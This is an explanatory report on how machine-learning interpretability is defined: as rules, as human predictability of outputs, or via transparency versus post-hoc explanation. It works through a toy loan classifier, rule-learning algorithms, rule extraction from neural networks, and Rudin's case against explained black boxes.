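# Definitions of interpretability in machine learning: rules, causes, and global and local explanation

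## What does it mean to call a machine-learning model interpretable?

In machine learning, a model is interpretable, roughly, if people can understand it. Banks, hospitals and courts act on the outputs of models, and often neither the staff who use a model nor the people whose loan or treatment depends on it can tell why it gave a particular output. Research on this problem grew quickly from about 2015, according to Molnar's *Introduction* to the textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning*. Researchers have not agreed on a definition of interpretability. Some call a model interpretable if someone can state it as if-then rules, others if a person can predict its outputs, and others, following the computer scientist Tim Miller, if a person can understand the cause of a decision.

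### Models, features and black boxes

In ordinary software, a programmer writes every instruction, but in machine learning the programmer supplies data and a training procedure builds the program from them. Suppose a bank has records of past loans. Each record lists facts about a borrower, such as income and earlier defaults, and these inputs are the *features*. The record also shows whether the borrower repaid, which is the outcome the bank wants to predict. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* calls this outcome the *label*. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, its *parameters*, so that its outputs come close to the labels. The result is a *trained model*, which Molnar's *Terminology* describes as the learned program that maps inputs to predictions. A *prediction* is the model's output, whether or not it concerns the future. A *classifier* is a model whose output is one of a few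 classes, such as "approve" and "refuse".

Some trained models are small enough to read. A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, so a model with five features has five weights to read. Neural networks, which pass their inputs through layers of such sums, can be much larger. *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018) reports that ResNet, a network that classifies images, has about 50 million parameters and carries out about 10 billion arithmetic operations on a single picture. A person can inspect all 50 million parameters and still not understand how the network classifies an image.

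Molnar calls a model a *black box* if no one can understand it by looking at its parameters. The term also covers a model that its owner keeps secret, even if the model is simple. A model can be a black box to some people but not to others. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) includes this in its definition, distinguishing opacity to the developers, who cannot follow the computation, from opacity to experts in the field of application and to lay users.

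### A general definition and its open words

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) defined a system as interpretable if it has "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human". They adapted the wording from a dictionary entry for "interpret", and Google's glossary still gives nearly the same sentence. The definition has lasted partly because people can accept it without committing to very much. It omits what is to be explained (Google's version adds "an ML model's reasoning"), and three of its expressions must be made more specific before anyone can apply it.

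Doshi-Velez and Kim conceded that a formal definition of explanation "remains elusive". The philosophers Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim treated an explanation as a kind of logical proof, while later writers wanted it to give some sense of the mechanism at work. The choice of definition matters for neural networks. Gilpin and colleagues pointed out that one can always give a perfectly complete explanation of a network by printing all its parameters and operations. For ResNet, such a printout would account for every output, but a reader would learn nothing from it.

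The definition therefore depends heavily on the word "understandable" but sets no threshold for it. Doshi-Velez and Kim asked whether two models of the same type are equally understandable, and how to compare a model that uses few features with one that uses few prototypes (typical past cases that stand in for the rest). They did not settle either question. They suggested, as hypotheses for experiments, that several factors might matter, including the units that make up an explanation, how many there are, and how they fit together.

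The phrase "to a human" makes interpretability depend on who is reading the model and how much time they have. A clinician who already thinks of autism and ADHD as developmental disorders can remember them as one unit, while a lay reader has to remember two. Experts may even prefer a somewhat larger model if it confirms facts they know. A nurse at a bedside has a minute to read a model, while a scientist may have days. Readers also have different goals. Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, in *A Human-Centered Agenda for Intelligible Machine Learning*, gave the example of a rejected loan applicant, who may want to know what change would get the loan approved. This is less useful to a data scientist looking for a bug in the same model. Leblanc (2023), in *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, went further and called interpretability an opinion, so two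 people may disagree about whether the same model is interpretable.

That seems to go too far. Once a researcher has named the people and the task, an experiment can test whether those people understand the model well enough for that task, and Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed giving the term its meaning this way. But until then, the definition rules out very little. It admits both a list of five rules and a large neural network that comes with a good diagram.

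### When a system needs to be interpretable

Doshi-Velez and Kim were more definite about when interpretability is worth having. They noted that ad servers, postal-code sorting and aircraft collision avoidance systems do without it, all computing their outputs with no human intervention. They argued that an explanation is unnecessary if bad results have no significant consequences, or if people have studied the problem so well, and tested the system so thoroughly in real use, that they trust it despite its imperfections. They did not say which reason applies to which system. The first presumably applies to ad servers, since a badly chosen advertisement does little harm, and the second to collision avoidance, where a failure could kill hundreds of people and trust has to come from testing.

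In their account, the need for interpretability arises from *incompleteness* in how the designers have formalised the problem, meaning that something the designers care about is missing from both the quantity the model optimises and the tests it has to pass. Incompleteness differs from uncertainty, which can be quantified and reasoned about. Engineers can put a number on the uncertainty in an estimate of a missile's position, and a bank with few past loans can calculate how uncertain its repayment estimates are. But if the bank also wants its model to be fair and has no full statement of what fairness requires, it has no comparable quantity to calculate.

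They described five situations of this kind. In ethics, their example is a "fair" classifier for loan approval. In science, the goal is knowledge, which nobody can fully define. In safety, nobody can list every circumstance in which a complex system might fail. Sometimes the objective is only a stand-in for the real one, as when a clinical system optimises cholesterol control and ignores whether patients will keep taking the drug. And sometimes two goals, such as privacy and accuracy, are each well defined, but the right trade-off between them is not.

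Wortman Vaughan and Wallach retell a 1990s project in which an explanation exposed such a gap. Researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were at high risk of death, so that hospitals could admit them. One of the models they tried consisted of readable rules, and when they read the rules they found that asthma *lowered* the predicted risk. The data did contain that pattern, because hospitals had sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where they did well. The rule correctly predicted what had happened in those hospitals, so no accuracy score on the same data would have revealed that it was dangerous to use for deciding whom to admit.

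This argument gives a reason to want interpretability but does not define it, and Doshi-Velez and Kim themselves expected that different gaps would call for different explanations. Reading a model also does not always close the gap. In Leblanc's fairness example, a bank can delete a sensitive feature, such as sex, and see exactly how its model uses the rest, but harmless-looking features may together carry the same information. The bank needs statistics on the model's decisions to find that out, and the model's text does not contain them.

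### Transparent models and post-hoc explanations

A year before Doshi-Velez and Kim, Lipton (2016) complained in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that papers routinely called their models interpretable without defining the term. He wrote that either everyone agreed on a definition that no one had written down, or the term was ill-defined and the claims had a "quasi-scientific character". His reading of the literature suggested the second, because researchers wanted interpretability for different and sometimes conflicting reasons and used the word for several properties.

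Lipton sorted those properties into two groups. *Transparency* concerns how the model works. A whole model is transparent if a person can step through the entire calculation in reasonable time (simulatability). Its parts are transparent if every input, parameter and calculation has a plain meaning (decomposability). The training procedure is transparent if, for example, someone can prove that it always arrives at one unique solution (algorithmic transparency). *Post-hoc explanations* come after training and give people useful information about a model, often without revealing how it works. Examples are a sentence in ordinary language, an image that highlights the influential pixels, a set of similar past cases, or a simple model that imitates the original near one input.

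Human decisions are interpretable in the post-hoc sense. People give reasons for what they do, although nobody can observe the process in their brains, and the reasons may be false. Lipton's example was university admissions, where citing virtues such as "leadership" has disguised discrimination. A developer who tunes an explanation method until users are satisfied could likewise produce plausible but false explanations of a model's decisions. Lipton also warned that his division between transparency and post-hoc interpretability is not absolute, since some post-hoc methods try to find out what particular parameters do, which is a question about transparency.

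This division undermines the common claim that linear models are more interpretable than neural networks. The claim holds for algorithmic transparency, but nobody can work through a linear model with many thousands of features in their head, and a linear model may need heavily processed features, with no plain meaning, to match a network's accuracy. Even a readable weight can mislead. For example, the weight that links vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age and infancy. Lipton noted that FICO, the American credit-scoring company, trains its models by logistic regression, a linear method, and gives interpretability as a reason. By his standard, that reason is incomplete unless FICO says which kind of interpretability it means.

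His complaint still holds for most of the field. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) used a language model to examine 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. Of these, 77% proposed a new method, but only 11% formally defined what the explanation was meant to achieve, and only 11% included a study with users. These figures are rough, because the model's answers matched the researchers' own on 88% of a sample of only 25. But even if the true share of papers with a formal definition were twice as high, nearly four in five would lack one.

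### Interpretability and explainability

Many authors use "interpretability" and "explainability" to mean the same thing, and those who distinguish them do so in different ways. Leblanc calls a model interpretable to the degree that a person can understand its decisions from the model alone, and reserves "explainability" for methods that produce explanations of the model. Moshkovitz and colleagues make a similar distinction, which roughly follows Lipton's two headings. Gilpin and colleagues treat explainability as the more demanding property, so every explainable model is interpretable, but not vice versa.

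Two other sources use "interpretability" and "explainability" in nearly opposite senses. In *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, the physicists Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) use "interpretability" for insight into a model's inner workings and "explainability" for the ability to connect them with knowledge of the subject. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a framework from the US standards agency, uses "explainability" for a system's mechanism and "interpretability" for the meaning of its output.

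Practitioners are also split. In interviews for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), 7 of 15 participants considered the terms interchangeable and the others did not. Zhong reviewed the dispute in *GFGE* (October 2026), found no consensus and added another pair of definitions. Because readers learn so little from the choice of word, this report for simplicity calls the disputed property interpretability throughout and distinguishes the terms only where an author does.

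### A small loan classifier

A toy example makes the rival definitions easier to compare. Suppose that a bank has a classifier with four yes/no features: whether the applicant has a high income, has defaulted on a past loan, has a guarantor (someone who promises to pay if the borrower does not), and has been in the same job for a long time. It works as follows:

*Approve if (high income and no past default) or a guarantor. Otherwise refuse.*

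The bank records length of employment, but it has no effect on the output. Four yes/no features allow 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 different applicants. Eight of them have a guarantor, and the classifier approves them all. Of the eight without one, it approves the two who combine a high income with a clean record, one with long employment and one with short. That makes 10 approvals and 6 refusals. Three applicants will serve as test cases:

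| Applicant | Income | Past default | Guarantor | Employment | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | low | yes | no | long | refuse |
| B | high | no | no | long or short | approve |
| C | low | no | yes | long or short | approve |

The formula specifies only which output each applicant gets. The bank could implement it as one line of code or as a neural network with thousands of parameters that returns the same 16 answers.

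Researchers who equate interpretability with rules would ask whether the bank can state its model as if-then rules, and whether the model still counts as interpretable if the rules only imitate a network. Those who prefer Lipton's simulatability would give a loan officer a new applicant's details and see whether the officer can work out the model's output in reasonable time. Those who follow Miller would ask what caused A's refusal, and whether the answer changes if A compares it with B's approval or with C's. Doshi-Velez and Kim, who also used a rejected loan application as an example, add the question of scope, which here is whether an explanation gives the reasons for A's refusal alone or the pattern behind all sixteen decisions.

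## Is a model interpretable if it can be written as rules?

*A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues, 2020) gives the most explicit version of the view that interpretability means rules. It starts from Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition and specifies two expressions that the definition leaves open. In the survey's account, explanations should ideally be logical rules of the form "if P, then Q", or something that people can convert into such rules. Understandable terms should come from domain knowledge related to the task, or from common knowledge where that is enough.

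The requirement about terms matters as much as the one about rules. A network that classifies photographs receives pixel values, and no one can relate a condition such as "if pixel 4,017 is brighter than 0.6" to the object in the picture. Zhang and colleagues would accept image patches, colours, materials or parts of objects as terms. For text they would accept words, but not the lists of numbers a network uses to represent them. Guidotti, Cinquini and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models*, likewise require every feature to have a meaning that its user understands without further explanation. They also point out that a rule generally works in only one direction. If its conditions hold, the output follows, but the same output may occur when they do not.

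Zhang and colleagues ranked four types of explanation from most to least explanatory: rules, accounts of what particular neurons respond to, scores for how much each feature contributed to an output, and similar examples. They ranked an explanation higher the less the reader has to add to it. A rule states the reason for an output, but a viewer shown an image with its influential pixels highlighted has to supply one, such as "the network chose 'bird' because of the beak", and may supply the wrong one. They acknowledged that people seldom insist on a full rule and often accept elements they can build one from, so the lower types still count as explanations, though incomplete ones.

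They also accepted that, by their definition, the source code of the Linux operating system is interpretable, even if it overwhelms a developer who tries to read it. The same is true of a very deep decision tree (a branching series of questions that ends in an output) and a linear model with a huge number of features, as long as the features have plain meanings.

### Learning rules from data

A bank can obtain rules directly from its records by *rule induction*. A common method is *sequential covering*, which learns one rule at a time. The algorithm looks for a rule that picks out only approved applicants, sets aside everyone the rule covers, and repeats the search on the rest until no approved applicant remains.

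Suppose that the bank has one record for each of the 16 possible applicants, labelled with the output of the loan classifier. The algorithm does not know the formula. It begins by checking, for each single condition, how many of the applicants who meet it were approved:

| Condition | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| guarantor | 8 of 8 | none left |
| no guarantor | 2 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| high income | 6 of 8 | 2 of 4 |
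| low income | 4 of 8 | 0 of 4 |
| no past default | 6 of 8 | 2 of 4 |
| past default | 4 of 8 | 0 of 4 |
| long employment | 5 of 8 | 1 of 4 |
| short employment | 5 of 8 | 1 of 4 |

In the first round "guarantor" is right every time, so the first rule is *if guarantor, approve*. The algorithm removes those eight applicants and counts again among the other eight. No single condition is now right every time. "High income" and "no past default" are tied, each right for 2 of 4 applicants, and the algorithm picks one, say "high income". It then looks for a second condition to add. Of the four remaining applicants with a high income, the two with no past default were both approved, so the second rule is *if high income and no past default, approve*. Only refused applicants are left, so the algorithm stops. The result is two rules with three conditions in total, and employment is not among them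 because it never helps.

According to *Optimal Pattern Detection Tree for Symbolic Rule-Based Classification* (2026), the 1988 algorithm PRISM works by the inner step, adding conditions to a rule until it makes no mistakes. Real loan records are messier than these sixteen, and two borrowers with identical features may differ in whether they repaid. A rule that fits every record may also describe chance patterns in the data. Later algorithms such as IREP (1994) therefore prune rules as they learn them.

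Sequential covering is also greedy: it takes the best-looking condition at each step and never reconsiders. A few different records could have broken the tie above the other way. The resulting rule would have been the same here, but in larger problems an early choice affects everything after it. *SIRUS* (Bénard, Biau and colleagues, 2019) reports that removing only 2–3% of the training data can give a quite different decision tree, and that greedy rule learners are similarly unstable. This makes such rules less credible as descriptions of the world, since an analyst who reruns the algorithm next month may get a different account of why people default. The rules still describe exactly how the model that produced them makes its predictions.

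### Why refusals have no rule

The two rules explain approvals. Applicant C, who has a low income and a guarantor, gets the loan because of the first rule. Applicant A, who has a low income, a past default and no guarantor, satisfies neither rule, so the bank can tell A only that no approval rule applied.

Rule sets that describe only one class have no rule for the other. *Learning Accurate and Interpretable Decision Rule Sets from Neural Networks* (Qiao, Wang and Lin, 2021) gives a medical example in which a person has a low risk of heart disease if they are 50 or younger, or do not smoke, or have both low cholesterol and low blood pressure. Anyone who meets none of these conditions is classified as high risk by default, so the patients who presumably most want a reason are not given a rule.

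For the loan classifier, a little logic supplies the missing rules. The bank refuses an applicant if the approval formula is false:

*not [guarantor or (high income and no past default)]*

*= no guarantor and not (high income and no past default)*

*= no guarantor and (low income or past default)*

*= (no guarantor and low income) or (no guarantor and past default)*

That gives two refusal rules: *if no guarantor and low income, refuse*, and *if no guarantor and past default, refuse*. Each rule covers four applicants, and two applicants, including A, satisfy both, so together the rules account for all six refusals. Either rule alone is enough to refuse A.

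The conversion is easy here, but it can require a very large number of rules. Suppose a model has ten approval rules with three conditions each, all on different features. It refuses an applicant who fails at least one condition in every rule, and there are 3^10 = 59,049 ways to pick one condition from each rule. The shortest set of refusal rules therefore has 59,049 rules of ten conditions each. So a model can be easy to state as rules for one of its outputs but impractical for the other.

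Antony, Sankaran and colleagues (2026) try to make rules apply to more people. In *Learning High Coverage Discriminative Parsimonious Rulesets*, they argue that existing algorithms favour accuracy and neglect *coverage*, roughly the share of cases the rules apply to. Their two algorithms have provable guarantees on coverage, and in their experiments average coverage was more than 2.5 times that of the next best method. Higher coverage should leave fewer people with only the default, though it does not by itself produce rules for the default class.

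### Rule sets and rule lists

The two approval rules form a *rule set*. Each applies independently, so their order does not matter and an applicant may satisfy both. In a *rule list*, by contrast, the reader tries the rules in a fixed order and the first one that matches decides. The loan classifier fits into a list too:

1. If guarantor, approve.
2. Otherwise, if past default, refuse.
3. Otherwise, if high income, approve.
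4. Otherwise, refuse.

The list uses three conditions, as the approval rule set does, and its second line gives a rule for refusing A. However, each line applies only to applicants whom the earlier lines have not decided. Read alone, "If high income, approve" is false for a high-income applicant with a past default and no guarantor. Proença and van Leeuwen (2019), in *Interpretable multiclass classification by MDL-based rule lists*, distinguish a rule's *support*, the number of cases that meet its conditions, from its *usage*, the number that it decides. The third line has a support of 8 applicants and a usage of 2, because the earlier lines decide the other 6.

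Reading a list from the top can also produce reasons with unnecessary conditions. Applicant B, who has a high income, no past default and no guarantor, gets approval at the third line. Someone who traces B's path would report all three facts, but high income and no past default would have been enough, with or without a guarantor. *No silver bullet* argues that for rule models in general, an explanation read off by hand may be correct and still contain arbitrarily many redundant conditions. An algorithm can remove them efficiently for decision trees and lists. So even a model that consists of rules may need further computation to yield a good explanation.

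In medicine, order can be an advantage. Wang and Rudin (2015), in *Falling Rule Lists*, designed lists in which the estimated risk falls from each line to the next, so that a doctor meets the patients in most danger first. They built this one from 961 records of breast masses found by mammography:

| Rule | Risk of malignancy | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| If irregular shape and age 60 or over | 85% | 230 |
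| Otherwise, if spiculated (spiky) margin and age 45 or over | 78% | 64 |
| Otherwise, if ill-defined margin and age 60 or over | 69% | 39 |
| Otherwise, if irregular shape | 63% | 153 |
| Otherwise, if lobular shape and density 2 or more | 40% | 63 |
| Otherwise, if round shape and age 60 or over | 26% | 46 |
| Otherwise | 10% | 366 |

A doctor who cares about only the highest risks can stop after a line or two. Reading the lines out of order can mislead, because the 63% in the fourth line is the risk for irregular masses after the first line has removed the older patients, whose risk is higher.

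To find such a list, the algorithm first collects frequent combinations of conditions (in the experiments, one or two conditions met together by at least 5% of patients). It then builds lists from these combinations and searches for better ones by repeatedly swapping, replacing, adding or removing a rule. The method is Bayesian, so the user states in advance roughly how long the list should be, as a probability distribution over lengths, and the algorithm looks for the most probable list given that distribution and the data. The search for the list above took 35 seconds on a laptop.

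### Measuring the size of a rule model

Researchers who build rule models rarely test them on readers. They usually measure size and treat it as a stand-in for interpretability. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, call simplicity a widely used and practical proxy for transparency. There are several ways to count, and they disagree even about the loan classifier:

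| Version | Rules | Total conditions | Longest rule | Applicants matching more than one rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rule set | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Refusal rule set | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Rule list | 3 | 3 | 1 | none, since the first match decides |
| One rule per approved applicant | 10 | 40 | 4 | 0 |

All four versions give the same 16 outputs, so these numbers measure how the rules are written, not the decision pattern they describe. The last column shows *overlap*. Overlap makes a rule set harder to use if rules that match the same input recommend different outputs, which can happen when an algorithm learns rules for both classes from noisy data. But low overlap doesn't guarantee clarity, since the worst version in the table has none.

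Chiu (2025), in *An Algorithm for Identifying Interpretable Subgroups With Elevated Treatment Effects*, adds up the lengths of all the rules, which gives 3 for the approval rule set. Qiao and colleagues add the number of rules to that total, which gives 5. Chiu's rules describe which people benefit most from a treatment, and Chiu caps both the length of each rule and the total length. *Predictability and stability testing to assess clinical decision instrument performance* limits its rule models for children with torso injuries to fewer than ten logical steps, so that clinicians can work through them in real time.

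A cap is one way to limit size. Another is to let the algorithm trade size against accuracy. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, states the problem as finding the model that minimises

*(misclassified training cases ÷ all training cases) + λ × size*

The number λ (lambda) is the amount of extra error one would accept to make the model one unit smaller. With λ = 0.01, the algorithm adds a unit only if doing so reduces the error by at least one percentage point.

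On the loan data, the unit used to measure a rule set's size can change who gets a loan. The full approval rule set makes no errors, while the single rule *if guarantor, approve* wrongly refuses two of the 16 applicants, an error of 0.125. If λ is 0.1 and size is the number of rules, the full set scores 0 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, which is lower and therefore better than the single rule's 0.125 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.225. If size is the number of conditions instead, the full set scores 0.3 and the single rule still scores 0.225, so the algorithm drops the second rule and the bank refuses applicant B.

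Finding the true minimum is computationally hard because the number of possible rule models grows explosively with the number of features. Greedy algorithms avoid the search, but Rudin warns that they might use 200 conditions where five would give the same accuracy. The algorithm CORELS can prove that its answer is optimal, using mathematical shortcuts to rule out most rule lists without examining them. Vidal and Ferry expect more methods of this kind. General-purpose solvers for one common class of optimization problems have become between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s, through better algorithms and hardware combined, although scale remains the main obstacle. Proença and van Leeuwen's algorithm avoids the need to choose λ. It favors the list that gives the shortest combined description of the list and the data, so each rule must shorten the description of the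 data by more than the rule's own length. On a dataset of 101 animals in seven classes, it found a list of four rules and a default that classified 87% of test cases correctly.

A reader needs more than a small model. Bénard and colleagues propose three minimum requirements for interpretability: simplicity, stability and predictive accuracy. Their own model of survival on the *Titanic* has only seven rules, and five or six of them stayed the same in tests on varied samples of the data. But the model makes each prediction by averaging the rules' outputs. For a first-class woman with an expensive ticket and no parents or children aboard, one rule gives a 95% chance of survival, the others give between 35% and 74%, and the model predicts about 64%. Each rule is short and readable, but no single rule is the reason for the prediction. Counting the rules doesn't reveal this problem, and only experiments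 with readers can show how much it matters.

### Extracting rules from a neural network

A bank that already uses a neural network may want rules that describe it. *Rule extraction* starts from the trained network and looks for understandable rules that closely match its outputs. *Rule Extraction Algorithm for Deep Neural Networks* (Hailesilassie, 2016) sorts the methods into *decompositional* ones, which use the network's individual neurons and weights; *pedagogical* ones, which use only its inputs and outputs; and mixtures of the two.

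A single artificial neuron is enough to compute the loan classifier, and it shows how a decompositional method works. Let each feature be 1 if present and 0 if absent, and let the neuron compute

*score = high income − past default + 2 × guarantor*

and approve if the score is at least 1. Employment has a weight of zero. The KT algorithm from 1994, as Zhang and colleagues describe it, first separates the features with positive weights (income and guarantor) from those with negative weights (past default). It then looks for combinations of positive features that reach the threshold by themselves. A guarantor gives 2 and a high income gives 1, so either will do. Finally it checks which negative features must be absent. With a guarantor, a past default lowers the score to 1, which is still enough, so the rule needs no further condition. With a high income alone, a past default lowers it to 0,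 so the rule has to exclude past defaults. The algorithm has recovered the two approval rules.

In a network with several layers, KT does this for each layer and then rewrites the rules to eliminate the hidden neurons. The number of combinations is a problem because each yes/no feature can appear in a rule as true, as false or not at all, which makes 3^n possibilities for n features. Separating the weights by sign reduces this to 2^n, but that is still about a billion for a single neuron with 30 features.

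A pedagogical method ignores the network's weights. It feeds inputs to the network, records the outputs, and uses them as labels for an ordinary rule learner such as sequential covering. It therefore works on any network design, but the rules are not guaranteed to match the network on inputs the method did not try. The usual measure of success is *fidelity*, the share of inputs on which the rules and the network agree. This differs from accuracy, which compares the rules with what borrowers actually did.

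Suppose that the bank's network computes the loan classifier exactly, and that a pedagogical method may use only one condition. Its best result is *if guarantor, approve; otherwise refuse*. This rule agrees with the network on 14 of the 16 possible applicants, all except the two versions of B, so its fidelity is 87.5%. Fidelity also depends on who applies. If 40 of every 100 real applicants are like B, the same rule has a fidelity of only 60%. Nor does fidelity distinguish wrong approvals from wrong refusals. The rule *if guarantor or high income, approve* also scores 87.5% on the 16 applicants, but its two errors are approvals of people whom the network refuses.

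Most of these methods date from when networks were small. Of the 14 extraction algorithms that Hailesilassie listed in 2016, one was for deep networks. Zhang and colleagues thought it unlikely that a single decision tree could faithfully imitate a modern deep network, and noted that newer methods mostly extract rules for a single input or a small region of inputs. Qiao and colleagues avoid the problem by designing the network as a rule set from the start. Each neuron in the first layer corresponds to one rule, and the output neuron activates if any selected rule applies. After training, one can read the rules exactly from the weights. But this network lacks most of what distinguishes a neural network from a rule set, so training it is just another way to find rules.

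### Rudin's case against explained black boxes

Rudin thinks that for high-stakes decisions people should stop extracting explanations from black boxes and train interpretable models instead. She argues that an explanation with perfect fidelity would make the black box unnecessary, since one could use the explanation as the model. Any less faithful explanation is sometimes wrong. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, it misdescribes one decision in ten, and the person who receives it cannot tell whether their decision is one of those.

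This argument is strong when each explanation goes to someone whose freedom or credit depends on it. It is weaker for a developer who can tolerate some errors and wants a rough picture of a model before testing it further. Rudin would allow such uses but would call the explanations something else, such as "summaries of predictions".

Her other objection is that even an imitation with high fidelity may use different features to reach the same outputs. Most models that predict reoffending use age and criminal history and do not use race explicitly, but in the American data race is correlated with both. An imitating model could match the predictions well with a rule about race, and a judge who read that rule would be misled about the original model. A similar mistake is possible with the loan classifier. If everyone approved last year happened to have long employment, and everyone refused had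 short employment, then the rule *if long employment, approve* has perfect fidelity on last year's records, but only 50% fidelity across all 16 possible applicants. A high fidelity score therefore means little unless we know which inputs it was measured on.

Much higher accuracy would still justify using a black box, but Rudin calls the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for data with meaningful features. Her best-known example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending from more than 130 factors. On data from Broward County, Florida, CORELS found a short rule list that predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18–20, for people aged 21–23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. Its error rates are similar to those of COMPAS. The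 list also needs fewer inputs, which leaves less room for data-entry mistakes. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, and errors are independent, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error.

The COMPAS comparison shows that a rule list can match a secret model, but not necessarily a complex one. Rudin notes that experts designed COMPAS without a standard machine-learning algorithm, and its documentation suggests that it would be interpretable if its owner published it. Experiments that compare rule models with complex ones on the same data provide better evidence. Wang and Rudin tested falling rule lists on records of nearly 8,000 hospital patients, to predict who would return within 30 days. They scored each model by the probability that it ranks a patient who returned above one who did not. The rule list scored 0.80, a random forest (a black box that combines many decision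 trees) 0.79 and logistic regression 0.82. On four public datasets, though, the lists scored between 0.03 and 0.06 below the best method. In spam detection, the scores were 0.91 and 0.97. Part of that gap may arise because falling rule lists must order their rules from highest risk to lowest, which ordinary rule lists do not have to do. Still, using rules sometimes reduces accuracy, though often only slightly for data in tables.

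For other kinds of data it may be large. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* argues that short rule lists and similar models cannot adequately represent many real problems, and cites the argument that doctors should use whatever technology gives patients the best results on average, even if it is opaque. Rudin acknowledges that interpretability is much harder to define for images, where deep learning has brought large gains, but she reports that she has not yet found a high-stakes problem that needs a complete black box. She proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well, which fits both positions fairly well. A weaker version would only require companies to report how well interpretable models perform. Vidal and Ferry think comparable interpretable models will often exist, because on many prediction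 tasks several different models reach nearly the same accuracy, and one can then choose the simplest.

Rudin holds that no all-purpose definition of interpretability can exist, and that rules are one of several useful forms for an interpretable model. Her argument therefore does not commit her to defining interpretability by rules.

### How long can the rules be?

Lipton denied that rules alone make a model interpretable. By his standard of simulatability, an unwieldy rule list can be less transparent than a compact neural network. The earlier examples support this, since most people could apply the one-neuron loan model, with its three weights, in a few seconds, but no one could read 59,049 refusal rules. He admitted that "reasonable" time in this standard is subjective, but thought human capacities were limited enough that people could disagree by only a few orders of magnitude.

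Zhang and colleagues knew of this objection and replied that such models are still interpretable. In their view, the number and length of rules measure only whether an explanation is "efficiently interpretable". They have a point, since a developer who wants to know why Linux refused to open a file can find the relevant lines without simulating the whole system. Lipton himself noticed that the work of using a model need not grow with its size. A decision tree with 20 levels of yes/no questions can have more than a million endpoints, but a person following one case through it answers only 20 questions.

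Without a limit on length, however, "convertible to rules" excludes almost nothing. Anyone can turn a classifier with yes/no features into rules by writing one rule for each input that gets a positive output. For the loan classifier, this takes ten rules of four conditions each. There are 2^784 possible black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels, a number with 237 digits, but the method still works for them in principle. Zhang and colleagues can reject the image rules because pixels are not understandable terms, but that objection does not apply to a huge network whose inputs are income, defaults and guarantors. They could reply that they define interpretability as an ability to *provide* explanations, so someone must be able to produce the rules, not merely know that they exist. That requirement would exclude many large networks, but it would still admit a list of a million rules.

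The same survey concedes that rules whose complexity nobody controls "will not be useful in practice". Its definition is therefore more convincing as a description of a good explanation than as a test of which models are interpretable. A test needs a maximum length for the rules, which depends on what a particular reader can do with them in the time available.

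## Is a model interpretable if people can predict what it will do?

A researcher can give people an input and check whether they can predict the model's output, instead of setting a maximum length for rules. This test applies whether the model consists of rules, weights or something else. Molnar's chapter *Interpretability* describes interpretability as "the degree to which a human can consistently predict the model's result" and cites Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*.

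In the original paper, Kim and colleagues called a method interpretable if "a user can correctly and efficiently predict the method's results". Molnar's version makes interpretability a matter of degree, which is useful for comparing models, but it drops the word "efficiently". Someone who needed an hour for each applicant could still predict a model's outputs consistently. The paraphrase has since spread, and O'Reilly's *Model Explainability and Interpretability* quotes a version of it as Kim and colleagues' own description.

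### The pilot study behind the definition

Kim and colleagues needed a definition to evaluate MMD-critic, an algorithm that summarises a dataset by picking examples. It first chooses prototypes that resemble much of the data without resembling one another too closely. It then adds *criticisms*, items from the parts of the data that the prototypes represent worst. For pictures of one dog breed, the criticisms included dogs in costumes.

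In the pilot study, four men saw pictures from six groups of related animals, such as different kinds of fox, and had to decide which group a new picture belonged to. Each man answered 21 questions, of which the first three were practice, and the pictures that illustrated the groups came from one of four sources:

| Pictures shown | Correct answers | Minutes per question |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypes and criticisms | 87.5% | 1.37 |
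| Prototypes only | 75% | 1.04 |
| Random selection | 55% | 1.31 |
| Large collection (100 per species) | 56% | 1.86 |

Random guessing would have been right about 17% of the time. The men were most accurate with criticisms but faster without them, and the definition does not specify how to weigh accuracy against speed. Prototypes alone led to more correct answers per minute, 0.72 against 0.64 with criticisms.

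The sample is far too small to decide between them. Kim and colleagues report four participants in the paper but three in their slides. Wittawat Jitkrittum (2017), who presented the paper to a reading group, listed the "3-4 human subjects" among his questions about it. In the published NIPS reviews (2016), one reviewer pointed out that randomly chosen criticisms might have helped just as much.

The study also differs slightly from how people now use the definition. The correct answer was the animal's true group, so the test measured how well the men understood the data. To test how well people understand a trained model, an experimenter has to score their answers against the model's outputs, including the wrong ones.

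### Prediction and simulatability

Kim and colleagues' definition resembles Lipton's simulatability, but it only requires a user to predict the model's output correctly and quickly, without having to step through every calculation. A loan officer who has watched a few hundred decisions might predict the loan classifier's output very well without seeing its formula. The classifier would then be interpretable to that officer under Kim and colleagues' definition, even though the officer has not simulated it in Lipton's sense.

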